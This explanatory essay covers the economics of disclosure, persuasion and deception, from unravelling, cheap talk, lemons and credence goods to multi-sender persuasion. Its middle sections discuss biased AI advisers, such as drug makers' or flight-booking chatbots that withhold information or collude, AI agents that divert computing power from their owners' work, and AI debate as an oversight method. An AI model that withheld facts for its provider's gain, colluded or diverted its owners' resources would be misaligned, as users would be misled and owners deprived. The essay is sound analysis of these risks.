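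Milgrom's salesman has no competitors. Unravelling needs only a buyer who can imagine better and worse versions of the product and asks which ones a seller would keep quiet about, so it applies to a monopolist as well as to a seller with a hundred rivals. It therefore gives weaker support than it first appears to the claim that competition disfavours deception. A rival with the same evidence could reveal what the seller hides, but whether it would want to is a separate question. The argument also assumes that the certificates are genuine, which rules out outright lies. It shows only that, under certain conditions, a seller gains nothing by withholding a fact it could prove.

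### When proof is costly or missing

Certificates are rarely free. If one costs $10, a seller with a score of 20 is left with $10 after paying for it. The products of the silent sellers, with scores from 0 to 20, are worth $10 on average, so the seller with a score of 20 gains nothing by showing a certificate, and disclosure stops there. Buyers then overpay for the worst products and underpay for those scoring just below 20. If a certificate costs $50, no seller discloses.

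Disclosure can also be wasteful when it happens. When certificates cost $10, about four in five sellers buy one, so sellers spend about $8 on average. The average price is still $50, as it would be if nobody had a certificate. Unless buyers use the scores for something other than deciding what to pay, sellers as a group gain nothing from this spending, like the job candidates who all inflate their reports.

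A less obvious condition is that buyers know the seller has the evidence. Suppose that one seller in ten never had a test and cannot prove it. Buyers can no longer assume that a silent seller is hiding a bad score, because some silent sellers are untested, and what those sellers offer is worth $50 on average. In equilibrium, buyers pay a silent seller about $24, and a seller with a score of about 24 is indifferent between disclosing it and staying silent. Sellers with lower scores pose as untested, so one with a score of 5 receives $24. If half of all sellers are untested, the price rises to about $41.

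Buyers who know how many sellers are untested pay silent sellers the right amount on average, but, as with the town's two liars, they are still wrong about the seller with a score of 5. Sellers can benefit from saying "We have no data on that", but most of that benefit would disappear if buyers could check whether the seller had run a test.

### Buyers who don't suspect silence

Unravelling also requires buyers to notice what a seller has left out and to take the omission as a bad sign. Suppose a fifth of buyers never think about missing certificates and pay $50 for any product without one, while the rest reason correctly. Sellers with scores below about 17 then do better by staying silent. The careless buyers pay $50 for products worth about $8 on average, and the presence of careful buyers does not protect them.

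In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested whether people treat silence as bad news. In their laboratory game, a sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and either showed it to a receiver or sent nothing. The sender could show the number for free but could not misreport it, and the receiver knew that the sender had seen it. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was higher. In theory, senders should have shown every number except perhaps 1, and receivers should have taken silence to mean 1.

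Senders showed the high numbers but often withheld low ones, and they gained from this because many receivers guessed too high when they saw nothing. The senders expected these high guesses, and their stated predictions were accurate on average. Since the game met the other conditions for unravelling, the failure came from receivers not being suspicious enough. Repeated feedback on their guesses made receivers more sceptical.

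Players guessing abstract numbers are an imperfect guide to shoppers, but in some ways the experiment gave the theory favourable conditions. Its receivers could see that a number was missing, and they knew that the sender wanted a high guess. A traveller talking to a chatbot may not know that a commission exists, and so would not notice its omission or have reason to suspect that the answer favours expensive flights. The traveller also rarely gets feedback, because someone who buys the more expensive ticket may never hear about the cheaper one.

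## Do rival advisers force each other to tell the truth?

A traveller who doesn't know about a chatbot's commission could still learn about it from a rival company. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked when competition between informed parties can make up for a listener's lack of suspicion.

Suppose the certificates score products from 0 to 100, and a careless buyer pays $50 for any product without one. Suppose also that a competitor has a copy of every seller's certificate and gains whenever the buyer thinks less of the seller's product. The seller will show the certificate if the score is 70, and the competitor will show it if the score is 30. The buyer always pays the right price without having to suspect anyone.

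This works because the two parties who know the score want opposite things. If the second copy belongs to an online marketplace that takes a share of the price, neither party shows a score below 50, and adding more such marketplaces doesn't help. Milgrom and Roberts concluded that competition is not generally enough for an unsophisticated listener, although sufficiently opposed interests can make up for a lack of sophistication. A listener who understands both the subject and the parties' motives may not need competition.

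### Full disclosure and silence as equilibria

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) studies advisers who decide what evidence to produce. Each adviser commits to a test, such as a clinical trial, whose result everyone will see, and the listener draws the correct conclusion from all the results. Nobody can misreport anything, so the paper examines only how much the listener learns.

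Suppose each of two advisers can run a test that reveals everything, and both do. If one cancels its test, the listener still learns everything from the other, so cancelling achieves nothing. Full disclosure is therefore a Nash equilibrium even if neither adviser wants it. This is because an adviser can add to what its rivals reveal but can't take anything away, as Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) stress in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*.

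But if both advisers would rather keep the listener ignorant, silence is also an equilibrium, and both prefer it to the honest one. In *Multi-Sender Persuasion*, Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2024) used neural networks to search for approximate equilibria, and found some in which no adviser does worse than under full disclosure and at least one does better. So the fact that an honest equilibrium exists is weak evidence that advisers will end up in it.

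Silence is harder to sustain when two advisers have exactly opposed interests. Either adviser can reveal everything, so neither can end up worse off than under full disclosure. Because one adviser's gain is the other's loss, neither can end up better off either. Information therefore stays hidden only when hiding it affects neither of them. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) shows that, for most opposed preferences, every equilibrium has full disclosure, even when the advisers can only run independent tests.

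Competition can also reduce how much a listener learns. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two companies each sell a drug that works for 20% of patients. Each company either publishes a test that tells patients whether its drug will work for them, or publishes nothing. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy a drug only if it is more likely than not to work. The table gives each company's share of all patients, with company A's figure first.

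| | B publishes nothing | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A publishes nothing** | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| **A publishes** | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

If only A publishes, most of the patients who always buy something learn that A's drug won't work for them and switch to B's. Each company therefore does better by publishing nothing, whatever the other does, although both would sell more if both published than if neither did. If they decided jointly, patients would be better informed.

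The result depends on each company being able to test only its own drug. If each could test its rival's, each would gain by exposing the other's failures, and full disclosure would become an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica proved more generally that competition is guaranteed to leave a listener no less informed than collusion would, whatever the advisers want, if and only if each adviser can always add any information that all of them could provide together.

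When advisers can disclose information only about their own proposals, adding rivals may help gradually. In Au and Kawai's *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), advisers competing for one customer reveal more as their number grows, but they reveal everything only in the limit of infinitely many. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that if disclosure is expensive, each adviser may disclose less when others disclose more, and an extra adviser can leave the listener worse off.

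### Misaligned AIs whose biases cancel out

Few real advisers have exactly opposed interests. AI companies, for example, may all want a doctor's patients to recover while disagreeing about which company's drug should get the credit. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove a result for such cases. Their game has three stages:

1. Each AI provider fixes a conversation rule, which determines how its AI will reply at any point in any conversation. The AIs all have the same information, some of which the user lacks.
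2. The user learns the rules and decides how to question the AIs and how to act on their answers.
3. A case comes up. The user talks to each AI separately and then acts.

Write u(a, y) for the user's utility, a number measuring how good action a is for the user when the true state of the world is y. Write U₁(a, y), U₂(a, y) and so on for the providers' utilities. Each provider cares about what the user does, and being consulted is worth nothing to it in itself. The central condition is that some weighted average of the providers' utilities comes close to the user's:

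|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε for every a and y.

The weights w₁ to w_k are zero or more and add up to 1, and c is a constant that corrects for providers' utilities being uniformly higher or lower. No provider's utility has to be close to the user's, and the user doesn't need to know the weights.

Collina and colleagues illustrate the condition with a doctor whose AIs come from drug companies. In an example with invented figures, the right drug is worth 10 to the doctor and the wrong one 4. Each drug's maker also cares about the patient, so it starts from the same values, but it adds 4 if the doctor prescribes its own drug and subtracts 4 if she prescribes its rival's.

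| Prescription | Doctor | A's maker | B's maker | Makers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, when A is right | 10 | 14 | 6 | 10 |
| A, when B is right | 4 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| B, when A is right | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| B, when B is right | 10 | 6 | 14 | 10 |

Each maker prefers its own drug for every patient, so neither is a trustworthy adviser. But their biases cancel out, so the average of their utilities exactly matches the doctor's, and ε is 0.

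Suppose drug A is right for 60% of patients and both AIs say nothing useful. The doctor prescribes A to everyone and gets an average payoff of 7.6, while B's maker gets 3.6. If B's maker has its AI reveal which drug each patient needs, the doctor gets 10 and B's maker gets 9.2, so it is not an equilibrium for both AIs to stay uninformative. The disclosure lowers the payoff of A's maker by 0.8, but A's maker can't prevent it.

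### Why the user gets almost everything

Let V be the utility that the user could expect from a single AI whose provider wanted exactly what the user wants. Theorem 1 states that in every Nash equilibrium the user gets at least V − 2ε. The proof is short:

1. Start from any equilibrium and imagine that one provider switches to the rule that the perfectly aligned provider would choose. The user could ignore all the other AIs, so the user now gets at least V.
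2. The outcome is the same whichever provider switches. This is an assumption, but it holds if the ideal rule lets the user learn the best action, since the user will then take that action no matter which AI revealed it.
3. In equilibrium, no provider gains by switching. Each provider's utility after the switch is therefore no higher than before, and the same is true of their weighted average.
4. The weighted average equals the user's utility minus c, give or take ε. After the switch it is at least V − c − ε. Before the switch it is at most E − c + ε, where E is what the user gets in equilibrium. So V − c − ε ≤ E − c + ε, which gives E ≥ V − 2ε.

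The average of the providers' interests is roughly the user's own interest. Since the user gains from being informed, at least one provider must gain by informing the user.

The theorem guarantees that the user can decide well, but not that each AI is honest. If drug A's maker has its AI recommend A for everyone, the doctor can still choose well as long as B's AI supplies the information she needs. An AI that always named the wrong drug would also do no harm in this model, because the doctor knows its rule and would prescribe the other drug.

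Biases needn't be equal to cancel. If A's maker adds or subtracts 4 and B's maker only 2, weights of 1/3 and 2/3 still bring ε to 0. But weighting can't cancel a bias that all the providers share. For example, both makers might value a cheap generic drug at 3 less than the doctor does. The generic works for half of patients. It is worth 10 to her when it works and nothing when it doesn't, while either brand is worth 8 to her for any patient. Without advice, she prescribes the two brands equally often. Each maker then gets 8 on average, but would get only 7.5 if she knew which patients the generic worked for. So both stay silent, and she gets 8 instead of the 9 she would average with that knowledge. The smallest possible ε here is 1.5, so the theorem allows a loss of up to 3.

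Two companies that run flight chatbots and earn more from expensive tickets are in the same position as the two drug makers in the generic example. Competition between them may reveal which airline is better, but neither gains by telling the traveller to take the train.

### A less calculating user, and a user who picks one AI

The second main result in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* covers cases where even a perfectly aligned AI could convey only roughly how good each action is. The user honestly reports their current estimates in every round of conversation and, at the end, picks better-looking actions more often than worse-looking ones. If the user's information and the AIs' information overlap enough, the user gets close to the best result possible with everyone's information. The shortfall is at most 2ε, plus allowances for errors in the estimates and for the occasional poor choice.

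The guarantee is weak in practice. It would take about 60 trillion rounds of conversation to bring the main bound on estimation error down to 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with a 10% chance of failure, when there are two possible actions. Real conversations might settle much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

In the third result, the user evaluates all the AIs and then uses only the best one, as a hospital might after a trial period. The user again gets at least V − 2ε, and this guarantee doesn't need the assumption in step 2 of the proof. If a provider switches to the ideal rule, the user chooses that provider's AI and hears from no other, so the outcome can't depend on which provider switched.

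Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion*, had already found that a listener who picks one adviser gets the full benefit of the advisers' information if the advisers are even slightly unsure of each other's preferences. According to Collina and colleagues, that result relies on each adviser having some chance of wanting exactly what the listener wants, whereas theirs relies on the weighted-average condition.

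### How often biases cancel

Collina and colleagues tested whether such averages exist. They had GPT-4.1-mini play an ordinary person scoring 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, and used those scores in place of the user's. They created 100 imperfect copies of this person by rewording the instructions. The best weighted combination of the copies had a mean squared error about 52% lower than that of the best single copy. When they repeated the test with film ratings from MovieLens, using real viewers' average ratings in place of the user's, the error fell by about 75%.

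A simple average did much worse, and on the film ratings it was less accurate than the best single AI. A user therefore can't get the same benefit by averaging several chatbots' answers. The theorem relies instead on providers' incentives to find the gaps in each other's advice.

Another test used OpinionQA, a collection of answers to American opinion surveys. Combinations of nine language models' opinions matched individual people's answers more closely than the best single model did. But the theorem requires a small error for every action and state, and all these tests measured average error, so a combination could do well on them and still be badly wrong about the one drug that matters.

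Most of the AIs in these tests were also noisy approximations of the same target. Random errors cancel out across enough AIs, but the number required can be very large. By the paper's formula, a problem with 10 actions and 100 states requires about 530 independently trained AIs to be 95% sure that ε is 0.1 or less. Real markets have a few leading providers, whose errors may well overlap.

The last experiments computed equilibria for five or six providers, using three small tables of utilities, two invented and one based on MovieLens. The user never did worse than the theoretical minimum and usually did better. In most cases, adding a second provider significantly improved the user's result.

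One of the invented tables shows how providers competing for a user can push each other into honesty. The user faces one of three situations, each with its own best action worth 0.92, and can always fall back on an action worth 0.78. All five providers get 0.70 from the fallback. Three of them each have a different favourite situation, where the best action gives that provider 0.95 and every other provider 0.10. Suppose the situations are equally likely and every AI starts by recommending the fallback. One provider can attract the user and raise its own average to 0.78 by having its AI reveal when its favourite situation occurs. That leaves a second provider with an average of 0.50, which it can raise to 0.58 by revealing its own favourite as well. A third then reveals the rest. The user ends up with 0.92, and every provider has less than it started with.

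### What happens when the assumptions fail

**The AIs know the same things.** Step 1 of the proof requires that any provider could switch to the ideal rule, which a provider without the necessary information can't do. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), a follow-up by four of the same researchers, allows AIs to know different things, but its guarantee covers only what the relevant providers all know. If only A's maker has seen a trial that went badly, competition may never reveal it.

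In *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information*, Teja, Ghalme and Gujar (2026) consider the extreme case in which each seller knows only about its own product. A buyer chooses the product that seems more likely to be good, as long as the chance is at least 50%. Suppose there are two products, each equally likely to be good or bad, and one seller is honest. The other seller makes the sale 37.5% of the time if it is also honest, and 50% if it reveals nothing. With two such sellers, honesty is the best reply to honesty only if each product has at least a two-thirds chance of being good. Teja and colleagues show that the buyer can always restore honesty by committing in advance to a suitable rule for choosing, which may include choosing at random.

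**Every user gets the same AI.** The follow-up also covers the case of several users. Suppose there are two providers, each with a favourite user. A provider gets 1/3 if its favourite finds the right answer and 2/3 if the other user gives up. If providers can treat users differently, each tells its favourite the answer, so both users learn it. But if a provider must offer everyone the same AI, as it does when it publishes a model for anyone to download, telling one user means telling both. Each provider then gets 2/3 if both stay silent and 1/3 if either reveals the answer, so both stay silent.

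**The rules are fixed and the user knows them.** A deployed model with unchanging weights fits this assumption fairly well. But companies update their models, and agents that remember past conversations can change their behaviour. Gentzkow and Kamenica note that when advisers speak in turn, one may withhold information it wants the listener to have, because revealing it would provoke others to reveal more. Users also rarely know an AI's rule in the relevant sense. For example, a doctor would have to know how often the AI recommends drug A to patients who need drug B, which she could learn only by comparing many recommendations with patients' outcomes.

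**Providers respond to each other.** Consulting advisers with opposite biases may not help a user if each adviser ignores the other. Collina and colleagues describe a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, where the defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and the lawyers' utilities add up to the judge's. If each lawyer plans as though the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, since the judge would convict anyway. The defence reveals just enough to get half of the guilty defendants acquitted along with all the innocent ones. The judge then averages 5/3, the same as convicting everybody without hearing evidence. The theorem's guarantee of 2 applies only if each lawyer takes account of what the other will reveal.

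*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) reports a result from Hossain and colleagues that even finding one sender's best reply to the others is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a fast method that works for every case. Real providers may therefore never reach the equilibria that the theorem describes.

**Providers don't collude.** When ε is 0, the user's utility is a weighted average of the providers' utilities, so no agreement can leave every provider better off than the ideal outcome. But side payments can still make collusion profitable. Suppose A's maker has a bias of 10 and B's maker a bias of 2, which still cancel with weights of 1/6 and 5/6. When a patient needs drug B, prescribing A instead gains A's maker 14 and loses B's maker 10. If A's maker pays B's maker 12 to keep quiet, both companies are better off and the patient gets the wrong drug.

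Providers with shared biases don't need to pay each other to collude. All five providers in the undercutting example would gain by agreeing to recommend the fallback. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) finds a related weakness in market discipline, using a model in which AI agents divert computing power from their owners' work. In the model, prices discourage the diversion, but less effectively when it adds to a risk that everyone shares.

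### Competing sellers in the laboratory

Human experiments test the assumption that listeners interpret advice correctly. In *Trust Me* (2023), Agranov, Dasgupta and Schotter had people play sellers whose product was either high or low quality, with low quality more likely. The seller told a buyer the quality, truthfully or not, and the buyer decided whether to buy. If the buyer declined, each got 5. If the buyer bought a high-quality product, each got 10, but if it was low quality, the seller got 21 and the buyer got nothing.

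If players care only about money, claims in this game are as worthless as the car dealers' "excellent". So the researchers also ran a version that simulated a conscience by penalising sellers for lying and for disappointing the buyer, and buyers for being misled. Sellers of bad products lied less, and there was more trade. In a third version, the researchers added a second seller, and the buyer chose between the two after hearing from both.

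Competition undid the improvement. Sellers of bad products lied more, apparently because buyers tended to choose whoever claimed high quality, and they lied even more after seeing a rival lie. Buyers interpreted claims correctly when there was one seller but trusted them too much when there were two. Trade increased, the quality of what people bought fell, and both buyers and sellers ended up with less. The theory didn't predict whether competition would change behaviour, since the versions with one seller and with two have the same set of equilibria.

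The result doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because these sellers knew only about their own products, made no commitments and could prove nothing, so neither could expose the other. It does count against the general idea that buyers are safer with more sellers to choose from. Agranov and colleagues cite two other experiments that differ on how well listeners cope. In Casella and colleagues (2018), competition also inflated people's messages, but listeners mostly allowed for it. In Goeree and Zhang (2014), competition made a market more efficient when sellers couldn't talk to buyers and less efficient when they could.

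### AI debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate as a way to let rivals expose each other. Two AIs take turns arguing about a question, and a person then declares one of them the winner. Each AI is trained only to win, so their interests are exactly opposed. The hope is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie" (quoted by Collina and colleagues), which would make honesty the winning strategy.

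Whether the premise holds depends on the lie. If one AI claims that the cheapest fare is $400, the other can refute it by pointing to a $200 ticket. But a claim that a drug is safe may rest on hundreds of studies, and finding the flawed one could take far more work than citing them all. The judge must also be able to recognise a good refutation, or the AI that merely sounds more convincing will win. In later theoretical work, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras therefore studied which questions an honest debater can win with limited computing power when the judge can consult humans only a limited number of times.

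## What if buyers cannot check what they are told?

Certificates and rival advisers protect a buyer only when somebody can show which claims are true. The owner of a well-kept used car may be unable to prove that the gearbox never sticks, and no rival has driven it. Both sides can then lose, because the mere possibility of lying may make the market fail, even if nobody ends up believing anything false.

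### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to show how this happens ("lemon" is American slang for a bad one). Suppose a car's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. A car of quality 1 is worth $1,000 to its owner and $1,500 to a buyer, and both values are proportional to quality, so every car ought to be sold. But only the owner knows a car's quality. Buyers know the average quality of the cars on offer, and all cars sell at one price.

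If that price is $1,600, owners who value their cars at more than $1,600 won't sell. The remaining cars are worth an average of $800 to their owners and $1,200 to buyers, so buyers won't pay $1,600. If the price falls to $1,200, more owners of the better cars keep them, and the rest are worth an average of only $900 to buyers.

At any price p up to 2, the cars on offer have an average quality of p/2, so they are worth an average of 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p to buyers, which is less than p. Above 2, every owner wants to sell, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. So no car sells at any price, and the market loses the average gain of $500 per car that trade would create if buyers could see each car's quality and had enough money.

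Buyers in this market have no false beliefs, since they judge the average quality of the cars correctly. The owner of an excellent car could tell them it is excellent, but the owner of a wreck could say the same. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes both what cheated buyers lose and the honest business it drives away.

Adding a thousand more owners, each with their own secret, would leave the average at 0.75p, because the calculation doesn't depend on the number of traders. In the ticket market, each trader's secret concerned only their own valuation, whereas here the seller's secret is about what the buyer will get.

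The complete collapse depends on the figures chosen, and all the cars would sell if buyers valued each one at more than twice what its owner did. Real used-car markets survive, partly because of remedies discussed below. Akerlof's evidence came mostly from other markets, such as health insurance, where applicants know more about their health than insurers do. In a 1956 American survey, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, but only 31% of those over 65 did. This difference fits the theory, because a higher premium drives away the healthiest customers first. But most medical insurance was group insurance, which Akerlof noted generally went to people healthy enough to work, so some of the drop probably came from people losing coverage when they retired.

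Streb and Torrens (2012), in *Honesty, lemons, and symbolic signals*, found that having some honest sellers makes trade more likely only if goods are traceable enough to prevent arbitrage. Otherwise, a dealer could presumably buy a car that its owner honestly described as poor and resell it as a good one.

### Talk that costs nothing

The car owners want the highest price whatever the quality, so their words carry no information. Advisers, however, often share some of the listener's interests. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel asked how much a partly biased adviser can convey when talk is free and nobody can check it. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk.

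Suppose a homeowner is deciding how much to spend on roof repairs. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10,000. A surveyor knows the right amount but would like the homeowner to spend $1,000 more, perhaps because the builder is a relative. Each of them loses the square of the gap between what is spent and what they would like. If $0 to $10,000 is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the right amount is the state of the world, and the surveyor's bias, b, is 0.1.

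The surveyor can't credibly name an exact figure. If the homeowner believed every figure, the surveyor would add $1,000. If the homeowner subtracted $1,000 to correct for this, the surveyor would add $2,000. Job candidates stopped inflating their reports at some point because exaggerating took effort, but a surveyor can write a large number as easily as a small one.

A rough answer can still be credible. Suppose the surveyor says "small job" if the right amount is below some cut-off t and "big job" if it is above. The homeowner responds by spending the average for that range, which is t/2 after "small job" and (1 + t)/2 after "big job". A surveyor looking at a roof exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between the two messages, or it would pay to mislabel roofs on one side of it. That surveyor wants spending of t + b, which must therefore lie halfway between the homeowner's two responses:

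t + b = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2] = t/2 + ¼, which gives t = ½ − 2b = 0.3.

The surveyor reports a "small job" if the roof needs less than $3,000 of work and a "big job" if it needs more. The homeowner spends $1,500 on a small job and $6,500 on a big one. The cut-off is $3,000 because the surveyor would like $4,000 spent on a roof that needs $3,000 of work, and $4,000 is equally far from both amounts. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) works through the same case. The surveyor never lies in this equilibrium, but a roof that needs $3,500 of work has $6,500 spent on it.

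A third message is impossible with this bias. The same indifference condition, applied at every cut-off, makes each range longer than the one below it by 4b, or $4,000. Three ranges would need at least $0 + $4,000 + $8,000, which is more than the $10,000 available. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, derives the general limit, which gives these results for the roof:

| Surveyor's bias | Most messages that can carry distinct information |
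|---|---|
| $100 | 7 |
| $500 | 3 |
| $1,000 | 2 |
| $2,500 or more | 1 (the advice is useless) |

There is also always an equilibrium in which the homeowner ignores the surveyor, who then has no reason to say anything meaningful.

When the surveyor's bias is $1,000, the homeowner's spending typically misses the right amount by about $1,760, compared with $2,890 without advice (these are root-mean-square errors). It typically misses the surveyor's preferred amount by about $2,020, but would miss it by only $1,000 if the surveyor had to tell the whole truth and the homeowner knew it. The surveyor is therefore also worse off for being able to lie, and would choose to give up that ability before seeing the roof.

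Blume and colleagues found that occasional errors in communication can help both parties. In the roof example, if one message in 126 arrives garbled, there is an equilibrium with three messages in which both do a little better on average. A homeowner who hears the lowest message allows for the chance that it is an error and spends more than the roof seems to need. The surveyor prefers this higher spending and so becomes more willing to report a small problem.

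If the homeowner hires a second surveyor with the same knowledge and bias, and follows the lower of the two estimates, honesty is a Nash equilibrium, because neither surveyor can raise the spending alone. But this equilibrium is fragile, because adding $1,000 to an estimate never hurts a surveyor, and if both do it, they both get what they want. Once the homeowner suspects this, the two surveyors are no more believable than one.

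Real people are less calculating than the theory assumes. Alempaki, Burdea and Read's *Deceptive Communication* (2021) reports experiments with 3,615 participants, in which senders could gain by misleading a receiver about whether the state was red or blue. Each sender chose between telling the truth and one kind of deception. When receivers would never find out what a sender had known, senders deceived less often if they had to tell a direct lie than if they could tell a partial truth or keep silent. But receivers were more likely to act on direct lies than on partial truths or silence, because they tended to take messages at face value. Senders' reluctance to lie therefore makes uncheckable claims more informative than the theory predicts, though receivers' trust makes the remaining lies more profitable.

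### Goods whose quality may never show

Economists classify goods by when the buyer can judge their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good, which a buyer can inspect before paying, and wine as an example of an experience good, which a buyer can judge only after drinking it. With a credence good, such as a surveyor's advice on roof repairs, the buyer may not know the quality even afterwards. The owner can tell that the advice was bad if the roof still leaks, but not if the roof received twice the work it needed.

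The term comes from Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). A mechanic knows what the car needs and the customer doesn't, and it is cheaper for one person to do both the diagnosis and the repair because the engine is already taken apart. Darby and Karni argued that sellers in a competitive market will therefore persistently prescribe more than is necessary. Garages are tempted to carry out needless repairs when their mechanics are idle, and to charge for repairs they never made when they have more customers than they can handle.

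Suppose a minor repair costs a garage $60 and sells for $100, while a major one costs it $300 and sells for $400. The garage makes $40 on the minor repair and $100 on the major one, so it would rather sell everyone the major one. A second garage would charge $80 to take the engine apart again and check the diagnosis. If the second garage is honest, the check saves the customer $300 whenever the first garage lied about needing a major repair, so it is worth $80 only if more than about 27% of such diagnoses are lies. Below that rate, customers do better to tolerate some fraud than to pay for checks, which is one way to interpret the phrase "optimal amount". The rate depends on the price of a second opinion, however many garages there are. If the second garage may also lie, customers will tolerate more fraud.

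Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, turned the argument into a formal model. Two suppliers charge the same hourly price and must fix whatever problem a customer brings. Customers differ in how impatient they are and how inconvenient they find a second opinion, and the suppliers can't observe either. Chiu and Karni proved that the model has no equilibrium without fraud, and that the amount of fraud depends on the length of each supplier's queue.

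Some evidence suggests that sellers treat informed customers differently. Chiu and Karni cite a study of the Swiss canton of Ticino, where the general population had a third more operations than doctors and their relatives. They also cite an experiment in Athens in which taxi drivers took passengers who didn't know the city on significantly longer detours. The taxi experiment is better evidence of cheating, because doctors who are patients may refuse operations for other reasons.

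*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) quotes the economist Victor Fuchs's estimate that a 10% rise in the number of surgeons per person leads to about 3% more operations, other things being equal. If the extra surgeons only competed for the same patients, the number of operations wouldn't rise. But some of the new operations may have been useful ones that patients previously had to wait for, so the figure doesn't measure fraud.

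### When a price list makes a mechanic honest

The economist Winand Emons replied in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (1997) that markets for credence goods can be honest. Customers can't judge the diagnosis, but they can often work out from prices and market shares whether the seller has any reason to lie.

In the example, a garage could cut the price of the major repair from $400 to $340. It would then make $40 on either repair and have nothing to gain from a false diagnosis. Customers who know roughly what each repair costs the garage can see this from the price list and will prefer that garage to its rivals. Competition then favours honesty, even though no customer learns whether a diagnosis was correct.

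Dulleck and Kerschbamer found that the market solves the problem in this way under three conditions:

- The customers are all alike.
- Diagnosis and repair are so much cheaper together that a customer who has had the diagnosis will go ahead with the repair.
- The customer can verify which repair the garage carried out, or the garage is liable if a cheap repair fails to fix the car.

If customers can't verify the repair, the $340 price no longer works, because the garage can bill for the major repair, carry out the minor one and make $280. If the garage is liable for fixing the car, it can instead charge a flat fee for getting it running, whatever is wrong. It then earns most by choosing the cheapest repair that works. But a flat fee attracts the owners of the worst cars, which is one reason it matters that customers are alike.

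Chiu and Karni's garages don't meet the first condition because their customers differ. The garages also charge by the hour and pay their mechanics even when there is no work, so any needless hour they bill in otherwise idle time is profit. The two results are therefore compatible. Competition among sellers of credence goods produces honesty when it pushes them towards prices that make lying pointless, and fraud when the customary way of charging rewards extra work.

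### Customers who don't know what to look for

A customer has to be sophisticated to infer a mechanic's incentives from a price list. Competition works differently for less sophisticated customers, because sellers compete over what customers think they are getting. *Asymmetric Information*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of consumers who buy an insect repellent that is too weak to work. Competition pushes the price down to the producers' costs, so the producers end up earning no profit from the fraud, but the buyers still waste their money.

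Suppose a useless repellent costs $5 a bottle to make and sells for $5. A producer who announced that it didn't work would lose its customers and gain nothing. A company with an effective repellent has a better reason to tell buyers, but if it is one of ten such companies, it would pay for the whole campaign and get perhaps a tenth of the new customers.

Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson found a less obvious reason for sellers to stay silent in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006). They studied products with expensive extras that some customers forget about when choosing, such as printer ink or hotel parking. In an invented example, a hotel spends $100 a night to provide a room and charges $40 for parking, which costs it nothing. Half of the guests don't think about parking until they arrive, and then they pay the $40. The other half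 know about the charge and park down the road, which costs them $10 in money and trouble.

The hotel collects an average of $20 per guest from parking, so competition drives the price of a room down to $80. A rival advertises: "Our room is $100 with free parking. Theirs looks cheaper, but they will charge you $40 to park." A guest who reads this can take the $80 room, park down the road for $10 and spend $90 in total. The honest hotel has taught the other hotel's guests how to get a bargain there, and it has gained no customers.

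If a share s of guests are naive, the room costs 100 − 40s dollars, and an informed guest pays $10 more than that. This is less than the honest hotel's $100 whenever s is above a quarter. The informed guests then have no wish to see the practice end either, since the naive guests are subsidising their rooms. The naive guests pay $120 for something that costs $100 to provide. Hotels make no extra profit from any of this. (If s is below a quarter, the honest hotel's offer is the better one for informed guests, and the hidden charge can't survive.)

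In the hotel example, competition at least returns the gains from deception to customers through cheaper rooms. In *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (2017), Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Takeshi Murooka considered what happens when the advertised price can't fall far enough to do this. A bank that paid people to take out a credit card, for example, would attract many who wanted only the payment.

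Suppose a card costs a bank $20 a year to provide, its advertised fee can't go below zero, and its hidden charges come to $50. With the fee at zero, the bank makes $30 on each customer, and the banks share the customers equally. If one bank reveals the charges, customers see what every card really costs and will pay no more than a card is worth to them. That bank can then win the whole market with an honest price just below that value. The table shows a bank's profit, averaged over all customers in the market.

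| Number of banks | Profit from silence | Profit from revealing, if a card is worth $30 | Profit from revealing, if a card is worth $15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $15 | $10 | nothing |
| 4 | $7.50 | $10 | nothing |
| 10 | $3 | $10 | nothing |

When the card is worth more than it costs to provide, competition ends the deception once there are four or more banks, because telling the truth is then more profitable. When the card is worth only $15 but costs $20 to provide, buyers who know the charges won't pay enough to cover the cost. A bank that reveals the charges would therefore destroy its own market, so every bank keeps quiet, however many there are.

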